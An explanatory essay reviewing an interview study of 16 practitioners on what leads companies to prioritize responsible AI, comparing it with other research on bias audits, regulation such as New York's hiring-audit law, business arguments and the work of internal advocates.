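# Angelina Wang, Teresa Datta and John Dickerson on what leads companies to prioritize responsible AI

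## The interview study and the question it asked

Responsible AI (RAI) is an umbrella term for work on fair machine learning, AI ethics and algorithmic bias. Algorithmic bias is the tendency of some automated systems to make worse decisions about some groups of people than about others. In a company, RAI work is mostly routine, such as checking whether a lending model is as accurate for women as for men, paying to have a dataset relabelled, recording where training data came from, or reviewing a product before launch and asking for changes. These tasks take money and staff time that other teams also want.

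Angelina Wang, Teresa Datta and John Dickerson interviewed 16 practitioners (people who build, manage or review AI systems in companies) about what had led their employers to make responsible AI a higher priority. They published the results in October 2024 as *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, in the proceedings of the AI, Ethics, and Society conference (AIES). At the time, Wang was at Stanford University, Datta worked at Arthur, a startup that sells software for monitoring machine learning models, and Dickerson held posts at both Arthur and the University of Maryland.

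### What prioritization means

The study is about prioritization, meaning how much money, time, staff and authority a company gives RAI when other work competes for them. Authority matters because even a well-staffed team can only make requests if it has no power to delay a launch.

Prioritizing responsible AI is different from being aware of it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of empirical research by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), defines awareness as recognizing that responsible AI exists and matters to one's organization, whether or not one has any responsibility for it. The review separates awareness from knowledge, the skills needed to do the work, and from attitudes, which are how much people and organizations value responsible AI relative to aims such as speed to market or model accuracy. Prioritization is closest to attitudes, but it shows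 up in budgets and staffing as well as in opinions.

A company can publish AI principles that no product team follows. It can also follow them faithfully, with a review for every product, and still ship products that are no fairer than before. Sociologists of organizations call such gaps between official policy, daily practice and results "decoupling", and Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to technology companies in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. A small check they made suggests how wide the gap between policy and practice can be. They wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

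A rise in prioritization therefore reflects how a company spends its money and who may overrule whom. An observer would have to measure the company's products to learn whether they then treat people better.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using RAI as an umbrella term creates a complication. One participant, who worked in manufacturing, said that people at the company were already well aware of fairness and privacy and that impact assessments and bias testing got "lots of great traction", while accountability, transparency and effects on labor were "murkier". A company that gives RAI higher priority may therefore be prioritizing only the better-known parts of it.

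### Neglect, and the barriers behind it

Wang and colleagues start from the view that companies seldom oppose RAI but neglect it because many other interests compete for the same staff and time. Ali and colleagues had heard much the same from their interviewees, who mostly called the product teams they dealt with "agreeable". There were exceptions, including a director at a large technology company who showed a resistance that a shortage of time doesn't explain, though it was not quite opposition. He bristled when the interviewer asked whether he had ever consulted the company's fairness team, and said such problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticized the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

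Wang and colleagues looked for successes. As background, they cite an earlier study of obstacles by Ali and colleagues, who interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and found three barriers.

One barrier is that product launches take priority. Product managers control the resources and the schedule, and leadership sets launch dates with investors in mind. An interviewee recalled teams that did not object to her suggestions but told her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Ethics workers often saw a model only after the team had trained it, when any serious change would cause a delay.

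Ethics is also hard to quantify in companies that reward people for improving metrics such as revenue or monthly users. Engineers who received a fairness toolkit asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer. A doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on user engagement said his task was to prove that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, but he never saw evidence that strong while he worked there.

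Finally, frequent reorganization breaks up the relationships through which ethics workers get anything done. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

Some of what Wang and colleagues report was already known from Ali and colleagues, who described ethics workers who avoided the word "fairness" and offered to help teams build a better product. Ali and colleagues' interviewees also said regulation would make leaders pay attention. Wang and colleagues say they add detail about how each motivator works, how it can backfire, and who can use it. A motivator here is anything that has led a company to give RAI a higher priority.

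Prioritization may be only part of the problem. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for use against human trafficking. These systems exist for an ethical purpose, so indifference or commercial pressure cannot easily explain why some concerns are not acted on. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that people still disagreed about what responsible action required, and that their professions and institutions shaped which concerns they recognized as ethical problems. They addressed some concerns in the design of the systems and narrowed or postponed others. If the same holds in ordinary companies, a bigger RAI budget will go to the problems that the company already knows how to recognize. The budget still matters, because a team that has noticed a problem needs time and authority to fix it.

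### Sixteen interviews

Wang and colleagues looked for people who worked, or had worked, at a company whose algorithms raised RAI concerns, and who had insight into or control over how the company set its RAI priorities. They approached their personal networks, posted on Twitter, LinkedIn and Slack, and asked participants to refer others. Between July and September 2023 they recruited 16 people from 13 companies. Ten were scientists or engineers, two worked in product roles, and four were managers or executives. Half of the participants came from companies with more than 50,000 staff, and a quarter from companies with 10 to 100. Three people worked in finance and three in entertainment; the rest worked in fields such as electronics, healthcare, hiring and social media.

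Wang conducted every interview herself by video, and each lasted 30 to 60 minutes. She worked from a loose list of questions and adapted it to each person's role. Some questions were about the company's history, such as what had prompted it to set up an ethics review or how the priority of RAI had changed with the economy. She also asked hypothetical questions about what it would take to hire someone to work only on RAI and what the company would give up for it. She asked participants who were not the chief executive, "How would you pitch fairness to your CEO?"

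The authors then analyzed the interviews inductively, which means that they drew the categories out of the transcripts and notes and did not begin with a theory to test. Wang coded all 16, attaching a short label to each point a participant made. She picked the six interviews richest in themes, and a second author coded those as well. The two pooled their labels, which gave 967 distinct codes, or about 60 per interview. Over five rounds the authors sorted these into groups until they agreed on 15 sub-themes under six themes:

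- External cues: bad press, public awareness of what AI can do wrong, and the wishes of customers.
- Regulatory pressures: the need to comply with the law, and reasons to do more than it asks.
- Organizational macro-motivators: a company's legal form, funding and stage of growth, along with neighboring causes such as sustainability and privacy.
- Company success: arguments that tie RAI to revenue, strategy or an edge over competitors.
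- Culture and individuals: the habits of a company, and particular people with the power or persistence to push for RAI.
- Effort and ease: how much work an RAI measure demands of the teams that must carry it out.

Participants cited external cues and regulatory pressures most often. All 16 mentioned publicity, above all the fear of bad press.

### Limits of the design

An interview study is useful for finding out which motivators exist and how practitioners experience them, but much less useful for measuring how strong they are. Suppose a practitioner remembers that the RAI budget grew after newspapers exposed a competitor's biased product. Many other companies saw the same headlines, and some of them may have done nothing. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not tell a motivator that usually works from one that worked once and that someone remembers. They also did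 not measure whether any product became fairer after its maker spent more on RAI.

The recruiting method narrows the sample further, because people who come through the researchers' own networks, or who answer a post about RAI and give up an hour for a $25 gift card, probably care about the subject more than most of their colleagues do. Wang and colleagues report that they reached "thematic saturation", the point at which further conversations stop producing new themes, by the last two interviews. This suggests that interviewing more people like the 16 participants would have added little, but it doesn't show what other kinds of people would have said. For example, no participant brought up collective action, such as employee protests and organizing, so Wang and colleagues leave it out of their six themes. They note that it is a critical component of power, and its absence isn't evidence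 that it fails.

Most participants were also describing other people's motives, since only four were managers or executives. To protect anonymity, the authors do not say which participant held which role, so when someone explains what persuaded the leadership, a reader cannot tell whether the speaker was present when the decision was made.

The participant counts also need some care. The authors often list the participants who made a point by number, and their table runs from P1 to P16, but two of these lists, one on legal compliance and one on presenting RAI as useful to the business, include a "P0" who isn't in the table. The most likely explanation is a numbering slip during drafting, but adding one to every number wouldn't fix it, because other lists include P16 and the table has no P17. Such a list can safely be read as "nearly all participants", but not as an exact figure. Wang also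 varied her questions from one interview to the next, so a participant missing from a list may not have been asked the question.

Arthur's *Research & Development* page describes Dickerson as the company's co-founder and chief scientist. Wang began the project there as an intern. In Arthur's *Meet Our Summer 2023 ML Research Fellows* (2023), she said she wanted to understand how companies think about fairness so that research could become more practical. The other fellow that summer, Namrata Mukhija, helped to recruit participants. Arthur sells RAI tools, so it gains when companies decide to spend more on RAI. TechCrunch reported in 2022 that it had added explainability and bias mitigation to its monitoring services and had raised $42 million. Wang, Datta and Dickerson disclose that two of them work in the industry, and nothing in the paper suggests that they distorted a finding. If the connection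 had an effect, it more likely influenced which questions seemed worth asking, since "how can we motivate companies to increase the resources they spend" is close to a question that Arthur's sales staff must ask. The three concede that their recommendations may be too accommodating to the world as it is.

The interviews are also three years old, and companies appear to have changed since then. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, cites a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which the share of businesses with no RAI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025. A policy is easy to adopt, so this drop mainly reflects stated commitments. The same survey found that jobs devoted to AI governance grew by 17% over a year, which is a better sign of prioritization.

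### The study beside 160 others

Deng and colleagues' August 2026 review lets readers see how typical the study is. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind it covers. They searched for peer-reviewed research that directly involved industry practitioners, through interviews, surveys, workshops or similar methods, and found 161 papers published between 2019 and August 2025.

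They report considerable progress. In papers from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not consider fairness or explainability relevant to their jobs, and those who tested for bias often did so on their own initiative. More recent papers describe dedicated RAI staff, routine fairness tests and internal policies. Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers, from the earliest years to the latest, report that companies often do not prioritize RAI over other AI development. Startups have the most difficulty. Many other researchers thus share Wang and colleagues' premise that neglect is the main problem.

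The review also identifies four arguments that practitioners use to win support: less effort, long-term profit and reputation, demand from users, and compliance with present or future law. All four appear among Wang and colleagues' themes. This overlap is only somewhat encouraging, because Deng and colleagues include Wang and colleagues' paper among their sources, and most of the other studies share its weaknesses. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers, with 27 participants on average. About 130 papers included people from the United States, only nine included anyone from Asia, and just two ran controlled experiments. A hundred interview studies can establish that practitioners everywhere give similar accounts of what moves their employers, but cannot rule out that those accounts share the same mistake.

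Deng and colleagues ask researchers to follow teams over long periods and to test RAI measures inside working companies. They also note that most of the 161 papers deal with predictive models, such as those that score loan applications or rank job candidates. It remains unclear how much these papers' findings apply to companies that build large generative models.

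## Pressure from outside: publicity, customers and the law

### Bad press

Fear of bad press came up in every interview. Practitioners can usually use a scandal at another company to make their case, and six participants told Wang and colleagues that it helps to have a list of such public failures ready. P15, who worked in electronics, called pointing to them "the most effective thing". P4, at a large financial company, used these "cautionary tales" to persuade managers or colleagues to support RAI work. A few participants found their examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that went wrong.

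This makes publicity easy to use inside a company, but a journalist has to uncover the failure first, and somebody has to record it where others can find it. Wang and colleagues worry that newspapers have less and less money for such work. Praise had much less effect than blame. The only notable example of its influence was a public ethics award that one participant's organization then felt it had to live up to.

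Tests of facial analysis software provide rare before-and-after figures on whether exposure changes products, which interviews can't establish. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well three commercial products guessed whether a face was male or female. *Gender Shades*, published in February 2018, named the companies and reported that all three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Researchers repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table gives the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups that each product classified most and least accurately.

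| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

Nobody had tested Kairos or Amazon in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Still, the three named companies all released better versions within seven months of the audit. They evidently could make these improvements but had lacked a reason to prioritize them.

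The repairs were narrow, though. *Saving Face* (2020) describes a later test on a different set of faces, run after Amazon had also faced a public audit and updated its product. For guessing gender, the gap was now 0.25 points at Microsoft and 0.5 at Amazon, compared with 19.1 at Clarifai, which the earlier audits had not covered. The audited companies still had large gaps on other tasks. IBM's response also caused a new problem. To make its data more varied, it built a collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

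Publicity seems to draw companies' attention to the particular failure that made the news. In some of the older studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies tended to test for bias after a public incident, and some told their staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases themselves.

P12's employer, a social media company, did RAI work but wouldn't talk about it or adopt any measure that would make it visible, because it was scared that someone would criticize the attempt. Hidden work can still help users, but nobody outside the company can check or copy it. Avoiding visible measures also rules out some useful ones, such as telling users why an algorithm hid their post.

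Wang and colleagues would like press coverage to leave room for honest attempts that fall short, but that is hard for a reporter who can see only the finished product. *Gender Shades* suggests a partial solution. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru sent the three companies their results about seven weeks before publication, and when they released the study they linked to results from IBM's updated product. Such a warning gives a company a chance to be seen fixing the problem.

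### Public awareness and the threat of a lawsuit

Press coverage also gradually makes the public aware that AI can treat people unfairly. Ten participants said this awareness had made it easier to get buy-in, although P14 thought RAI was becoming less fashionable. Some of the pressure comes through consultants. P10 explained that consultants base their advice on what they expect to matter next, so when a topic is already in the news, their expectation can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Someone had also told P4 that an outside adviser can push for changes more easily than an employee.

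Eleven participants mentioned that generative AI had further raised awareness of RAI, but in many cases it increased the urge to launch products even more. P11 said that more people now saw why RAI mattered, but that it still "got less momentum than the business". If so, practitioners can have a larger audience than before but less influence. This was in 2023, at the height of the first wave of excitement about chatbots.

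P8, at a large entertainment company, said that the more the press covers a problem, the more likely someone is to sue, even where no law clearly forbids the conduct. Even a weak suit may last long enough to reach discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit at which each side can make the other hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Embarrassing internal messages may then come out, harming the company even if it wins. A practitioner can therefore argue for fixing a problem without showing that it breaks the law.

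A company's lawyers can also use the same argument against RAI. A bias test leaves a record, and in discovery a company that found a gap and did nothing may look worse than one that never checked, so cautious lawyers may advise against testing. P8 likewise said that companies may be unsure whether doing RAI work at all exposes them to risk. Whether the argument favors RAI probably depends on whether the company intends to fix what it finds.

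Sometimes a plaintiff might not need discovery, because executives have already made damaging statements in public. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They meant far more powerful AI than the ordinary products that Wang and colleagues mainly asked about, but a plaintiff could still quote a warning like that in court. A company that notices this may conclude that being candid about risk is dangerous, as P12's employer already more or less believed.

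### Customers

Thirteen participants mentioned customers, a term Wang and colleagues use for both business clients and individual users. Banks and healthcare companies cared most about how customers saw their conduct. People hand them their savings or medical records, and P9 pointed out that a bank loses trust when its brand is damaged.

In other industries the pressure depends more on whom a company wants to sell to. P7 worked at a hiring company with fewer than 100 staff. It needed the trust of underserved communities and of small businesses that could not risk using a biased system. Without them, P7 said, "we will not make profits, we won't get customers." Fairness was close to a requirement for the company's survival. A more typical seller of hiring software sells to employers, but the people it may treat unfairly are job applicants, who have no say in what employers buy. Customer pressure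 is weakest in cases like this, where the people harmed are not the customers.

Customers can switch to another product or refuse to buy. P8 recalled boycotts and grassroots campaigns that had changed what companies prioritized. Wang and colleagues give DuckDuckGo, a search engine, and Signal, a messaging app, as companies built on demand for privacy. That both examples concern privacy may reflect the public's priorities. Deng and colleagues describe a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues in which the American public tended to see safety and privacy as the most important parts of RAI, while AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance. A company that follows its customers may therefore spend more on privacy without doing more about fairness.

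The rest of the evidence on customers is thin. Deng and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once staff could show that customers were asking for it. This suggests practitioners could look for specific requests from clients, which are harder to dismiss than a general claim that people value trust. But the evidence is again practitioners' own accounts of what persuaded their employers.

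### Fines, preparation and self-regulation

Nearly all participants gave legal compliance as a reason to prioritize responsible AI. P10 explained that a company that is liable may have to pay billions. Legal pressure works only where a law already applies and someone enforces it.

Some companies go further than the law requires because they expect it to get stricter. P13, who worked in finance, said their company already followed a much stricter standard than the current one so that it would be prepared for a change. Other companies hope to prevent a stricter law. P8 argued that if companies do nothing voluntarily, lawmakers will impose requirements that are harder to meet than the voluntary work would have been. The two motives can produce similar policies, but a company preparing for a rule has to be able to meet it, while one hoping to prevent a rule only has to convince lawmakers that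 it is unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues infer that regulators can influence companies merely by signaling their plans. Deng and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a much larger body of research. In many of the papers they reviewed, companies wrote internal policies, created RAI jobs and set aside money while enforcement was still some way off. Practitioners cited the EU's AI Act to argue for such measures before it applied to them, and the argument worked best in companies that already had a strong legal department.

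Existing law also seems to influence RAI practice. European practitioners often traced their knowledge of RAI to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and in four surveys that asked practitioners to compare RAI concerns, privacy ranked first. Yet a few studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws have applied for years, found that companies formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it.

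Most of this evidence comes from asking practitioners what prompted their employers to act, but Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*. They surveyed more than a thousand managers in the United States and randomly assigned some to read about a proposed general AI law, the agency that oversees their industry, existing law on matters such as employment and civil rights, or a privacy law like California's. They compared these managers' answers with those of a control group.

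All four kinds of information made managers place more importance on the safety of AI, but none made them care more about layoffs. As the same researchers explain in Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, the response was weaker for bias and transparency, perhaps because these are harder to measure than accidents. All four also reduced the number of business processes in which managers planned to use AI, and this trade-off was sharper in smaller firms. Managers who read about regulation, except those who read about privacy law, moved two to three percentage points of a hypothetical AI budget into strategy, mainly by cutting staff training and purchases from vendors.

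So the prospect of regulation changes what managers say they care about, which is part of what the participants claimed. It's less clear that RAI would benefit, because the budget had no line for RAI and the researchers measured the managers' intentions, not their later actions. Using less AI may also spare people some harm, but that is different from checking more carefully the AI a company does use.

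### When the law gets in the way

Five of Wang and colleagues' participants described legal pressure, real or imagined, that had held RAI back. The best-known difficulty is that some laws restrict companies from collecting or using data on gender, which they need to check whether, for example, a lending model makes more mistakes about women than about men. P15 said that their company sometimes got around this by collecting pronouns instead, because the law permitted collecting pronouns but not gender. A court might treat the two as the same thing because they are so closely linked, and pronouns don't help measure bias by race or disability.

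P12 often could not tell what a regulation required or prohibited, and said that more regulation in low-risk areas could mean extra work for little benefit. P8 objected to blanket requirements that companies must follow even where they make no sense.

P4 feared that work beyond the current rules might conflict with future ones, and saw this as a reason to do no more than the law requires. P13 reasoned the opposite way, although both worked in finance at companies with more than 50,000 staff. They may have had different products or different lawyers. But P4's reasoning suggests that a vague announcement of future rules could make some companies wait, and that regulators who want early action need to say roughly what they will require.

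### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 gives some idea of what happens when a law directly requires RAI work. Since July 2023, after two postponements, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants have needed a yearly independent audit comparing how the tool treats people of different races and sexes. They must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

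Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges this for itself, so two employers can use the same software and reach opposite answers. From outside, an employer that ignores the law looks the same as one that it doesn't cover, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

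The penalties give employers little reason to publish when in doubt. Wright and colleagues estimate that an employer could owe at most $547,500 a year, and the city acts only on complaints. But publishing an audit that reveals a racial gap could lead to a discrimination case that costs far more. One possible explanation they give for the missing reports is that some employers did the audit and kept it private for this reason. If so, P10's point about liability still holds, but the larger liability here comes from publishing.

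The law did create a market for auditors and make some information public. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 audits published by early November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although according to an industry report over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening. New York's experience suggests that a duty to publish audits does little when companies can decide whether it applies to them. It is only weak evidence against regulation in general, because a law with larger fines and a regulator that could investigate on its own initiative might have done better.

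Employers with bad results had the most reason not to publish their audits, so the published ones, most of which look reassuring, are a doubtful sample. The audits also lack demographic data for some applicants, which can affect whether a tool passes. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by American regulators, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.8 and the tool just passes. But if another 20 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the true rate for women is 40 out of 120 and the ratio falls to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could fall below the threshold in this way once applicants with missing data are taken into account.

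## Making the case inside a company: profit, measurement and effort

Publicity, customers and laws can give a company reasons to act, but somebody inside it still has to ask for the money. Practitioners usually make a business case, arguing that the company should fund RAI because it would help the company get something it wants. Nearly all of Wang and colleagues' participants talked about presenting RAI as useful to the business.

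P4, who worked in finance, gave a simple version of the profit argument. A lender that unfairly rejects people who would have repaid is turning away business, so P4 would ask, "Why are you leaving customers on the table?" The argument works only if RAI serves the company's aim better than other uses of the same money. It also justifies only some RAI work, because it gives a lender no reason to treat unprofitable applicants fairly.

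### What the company stands to gain

Some companies want to use RAI to stand out from competitors. Seven participants mentioned news about companies that had mistreated or dismissed their RAI teams, which gave others a chance to look better. P5's manufacturing company wanted to distinguish itself from large technology companies that had visibly cut back. P10 said it is easier to compete with richer companies on RAI than on generative AI, which takes enormous computing power.

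Customers can rarely check what they are getting, which weakens the business case. P8 said that companies were competing to look responsible about advanced AI but didn't have to do much, because "no one agrees on what's enough". If a company can stand out by talking about responsible AI, it doesn't necessarily have a business reason to do the work.

P10 also appealed to "ethical debt", the idea that ethical work a company puts off now will be harder to do later. The term comes from "technical debt", programmers' name for shortcuts in code that take more time to repair later. P8 similarly said that adjusting course early is much easier than scrambling afterwards. This is plausible for a problem such as a badly labelled dataset. A team that corrects the labels only after training a model on them may have to retrain the model.

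But a borrower has to repay a debt, whereas an unfair model may harm the people it rejects rather than the company that built it. The company suffers only if a customer, court or journalist holds it accountable. Early work can also be wasted. P13 said thousands of teams at their company were working on thousands of models, about 80% of which never got beyond a proof of concept. Reviewing them all from the start would mostly mean reviewing models that nobody will use. The ethical debt argument is therefore more convincing once a product is likely to launch, even though some of the important decisions have been made by then.

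Practitioners also appeal to values the company already professes. If the chief executive has written to staff about rigor and quality, P11 suggested, a practitioner can present RAI as part of both. P6 found it easier to raise RAI after the company rewrote its values to include "user-centricity". This approach takes little effort, and management has already accepted the premise. But such values are usually vague enough to support the other side too. For example, a manager who wants to launch next week can appeal to user-centricity by saying that users are waiting.

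Participants adapted these arguments to their listeners. P8 knew people who cared deeply about AI safety and could come to care about fairness if it was presented as a long-term benefit to people, but not as compliance. When a team wanted as much data as possible, P5 told them that users would share more if the product were more transparent. That argument may well have won support for transparency, but people worried about privacy might not like using transparency to collect more data.

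### When something else is more urgent

Ten participants said that RAI ultimately comes second to a useful product and financial success. P6 pointed out that a company needs revenue to pay the people who would solve the RAI problem. P13 doubted that any company would care much about fairness "until it starts hurting their wallets". P4 objected that treating RAI and usefulness as rivals is often a failure of imagination. That is sometimes true, but a launch date creates a real conflict. The harm from a delay is immediate and easy to see, while the benefit of a fairer product may come years later and help a different team's budget.

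Even a manager who accepts the business case may lose out personally by acting on it. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management about the responsible use of generative AI. One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as a challenge.

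Some companies have begun to count RAI work in staff evaluations. In studies from before 2023, people who documented their models mostly did so on their own initiative. Deng and colleagues cite two recent studies in which good documentation for the continuing evaluation of models counted toward some practitioners' performance targets, and these practitioners kept doing the work although it was laborious. However, documents are easier to count than fair decisions, and practitioners in other studies worried that documentation was becoming a box-ticking exercise.

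Deng and colleagues also report more generally that, in many studies, practitioners said arguments from profit were more likely to produce surface-level compliance than real change. That makes sense, because a manager who funds RAI for profit has a reason to stop once additional work is no longer profitable. Practitioners may still have reason to use the argument, since the likely alternative in many companies is no funding at all.

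### Both numbers and a story

Three participants found that combining a number with a story helped them win support for responsible AI. According to P6, the story shows colleagues "what a user actually experiences", while the number gives decision-makers something to compare with their other priorities. Participants often found the story easier to produce, and seven wanted better ways to measure responsible AI.

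A disparity is difficult to sum up in one number because a practitioner can make the same lender look better or worse by choosing to report either the gap between two groups' approval rates or their ratio. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. The gap is 15 percentage points, and the ratio is 0.75. If the lender approved only 12% and 9%, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the gap would be 3 points.

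Neither figure measures how much harm the lender did, which depends on how many of the rejected applicants could have repaid a loan and what happened to them afterwards. One may have borrowed elsewhere at a slightly higher rate, and another may have lost a home. The figures also leave out how much revenue the lender lost, which its managers probably most want to know.

People who don't understand a measure can easily misuse it. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues in which many practitioners ran all the fairness metrics in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that a model was fair.

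Demanding a number can also block good work. Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025), in *RAI Advocacy*, interviewed 22 self-described RAI advocates. One recalled a boss asking how much carbon a proposed research project would remove, which was "an impossible ask". Others found metrics useful for showing progress, but some worried that metrics made harms seem impersonal.

Wang and colleagues want better measures, but they expect some ambiguity to remain and recommend teaching decision-makers to tolerate it. Managers already tolerate ambiguity when they pay for legal advice and brand advertising without knowing exactly what they get in return.

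### The people who make the case

The same argument can succeed in one company and fail in another. Four participants called their company's culture its "DNA", which suggests they thought it would be hard to change. P10 worked for a company based outside the United States, in a country where people rarely change jobs. P10 said employees there came to identify with the company and so cared more about whether it behaved ethically. P13 thought finance companies could integrate RAI better because they weren't constantly trying to be at the cutting edge.

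Executives can sometimes make responsible AI a priority themselves. One participant's chief executive was inspired by attending FAccT, a research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. But one person's wish was enough only when that person had sufficient power, when the company was hierarchical, or when it was small and its leaders agreed on its mission. P8 said that some executives hold back because they don't want to set a precedent that others will hold them to, or because they remember an earlier attempt that didn't succeed.

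In a survey by Smith and colleagues, respondents who reported leadership commitment to responsible AI had between 1.9 and 4.4 times the odds of adopting each of eight practices, such as bias testing or protecting private data. If 20% of people without such leaders ran audits, four times the odds would mean that 50% of people with such leaders did, not 80%. The same people reported both the leadership and the practices, so the survey can't establish that one caused the other. Clear incentives were significantly associated with audits and bias tests, which need more staff and money, but not with protecting private data or documenting models, which one person can often do alone.

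Most of the people who argue for RAI are not executives. Duran and colleagues interviewed 22 advocates, 16 of them at a single large technology company where two of the researchers also worked. Only eight of the 22 had RAI in their job descriptions. The researchers identified five challenges the advocates faced and 14 strategies they used to deal with them.

| Challenge | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Colleagues have not heard of RAI | Speak up when a relevant topic arises; give real or personal examples; learn what each audience cares about |
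| They don't see how it applies to their product | Show its business value; point to company policy; build on values they already hold |
| They see advocates as opponents | Offer a partnership; stress shared goals; avoid the term "RAI"; talk through what could go wrong |
| People are unsure whether a product raises a concern | Bring together different kinds of expertise; write short, specific documents |
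| People are unsure what to do about a concern | Accept partial improvements; build a network of allies |

Much of this matches what Wang and colleagues heard. Advocates in both studies pointed to past failures, tied RAI to business goals and settled for small improvements. One of Duran and colleagues' participants would tell a product team, "I'm not here to block you." P5 likewise said, "We try to be a steering wheel." The six advocates from other organizations gave accounts very similar to those of the 16 at the main company. Neither research team observed whether these strategies changed listeners' minds.

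Duran and colleagues say much more about how hard advocacy is on the people who do it. None of their participants had formal training in negotiation. One described asking for resources and "getting shut down over and over again". Another complained that leaders claimed to love RAI but didn't include it in the company's objectives or recognize people for the work. Many took these refusals personally because they had started doing RAI work out of conviction, often on top of their normal jobs.

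Seven of Wang and colleagues' participants said this work often falls to people from marginalized groups, who frequently do it as volunteers and gain little for their careers. These advocates also have to be unusually agreeable. P11 said resistant colleagues would warm up, but only after seeing over time that an advocate was thoughtful and easy to work with. Three participants mentioned burnout. P11 explained that an engineer who has trouble with a manager can move to another team, but a company often has only one RAI team. An RAI worker with the same problem may have to leave, and the company then loses what that person knew.

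Telling a story can also be riskier for these advocates. One participant in Duran and colleagues' study had grown up in East Africa and used that experience to notice cultural gaps that others missed. But when this advocate presented an RAI goal to an executive as something customers cared about, the executive "kept bringing it back to race and racism". Some advocates responded to such experiences by working mainly with people who already cared, which is understandable but leaves the most resistant teams alone.

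Duran and colleagues recommend making advocacy a formal, rewarded part of people's jobs. They argue that a company policy cannot replace advocates, because someone still has to work out what the policy requires for each product. Their case would be stronger with evidence on whether companies that pay for advocacy keep their advocates longer.

### Good intentions and ethics teaching

When asked why people adopted RAI, nine of Wang and colleagues' participants mentioned individuals who were "good" or wanted to do the right thing. P11 found that appealing to colleagues' morals often worked. However, P8 had seen enthusiasts start measuring bias with a definition the company had already rejected. In a 2022 study that Deng and colleagues describe, some practitioners tried to make a model fairer just by removing data on sex. This may change little, because a model can often infer sex from other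 information.

Wang and colleagues therefore think ethics courses may focus too much on teaching future engineers and executives to identify and resolve ethical problems themselves. They would instead teach students how difficult this work is, that it is never finished, and how to work with experts.

This could prevent some well-meant mistakes, but someone who learns that ethics belongs to experts may stop thinking about it. P5 said engineers already took the view that "we just make stuff". Some product managers who spoke to Smith and colleagues, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had made sure their AI was responsible. Students would also need to learn that they are still responsible for finding out whether anyone consulted the expert and what happened to the advice. The lesson is useful only in companies that employ enough experts to advise them.

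### Asking for less effort

Nine participants said that companies are much more likely to adopt RAI measures that are easy. One way to reduce the effort is to attach RAI to a change already under way. P1 used a move to new hardware to make an RAI change. P13 suggested that a team already paid to curate data could check it for fairness too. The existing project provides the staff and budget, but it determines the timing, so a product that nobody plans to change may stay unfair for years.

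P5 used paperwork as both a reward and a threat. Teams that could demonstrate their responsible AI work had fewer compliance forms to fill in. This is clever if the forms do little good, though the company might then do better to abolish them for everyone. If the forms protect users, the company is giving up one safeguard to get another.

Seven participants said that coworkers saw responsible AI as grunt work. Wang and colleagues suggest emphasizing its difficult technical problems, which might attract engineers, but they are uneasy about having to make fairness fun before anyone will work on it.

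P12 dealt with launch dates by using "time-boxes". A team agrees to delay its launch by a fixed number of weeks and must show during that time that it is making an effort on RAI. Teams accept this more readily because they know when the delay will end. However, users benefit only as much as the product improves. If the invented lender's team worked hard for four weeks and reduced the approval gap from 15 points to 14, it would have kept its promise, but rejected applicants would hardly notice.

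A company could require a result instead, such as a gap below 5 points, but then the team would no longer know when it could launch. The company would also have to agree on the right number, which is the problem practitioners already have with measurement. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the fixed delay but have someone with the authority to stop the launch review the results when the delay ends.

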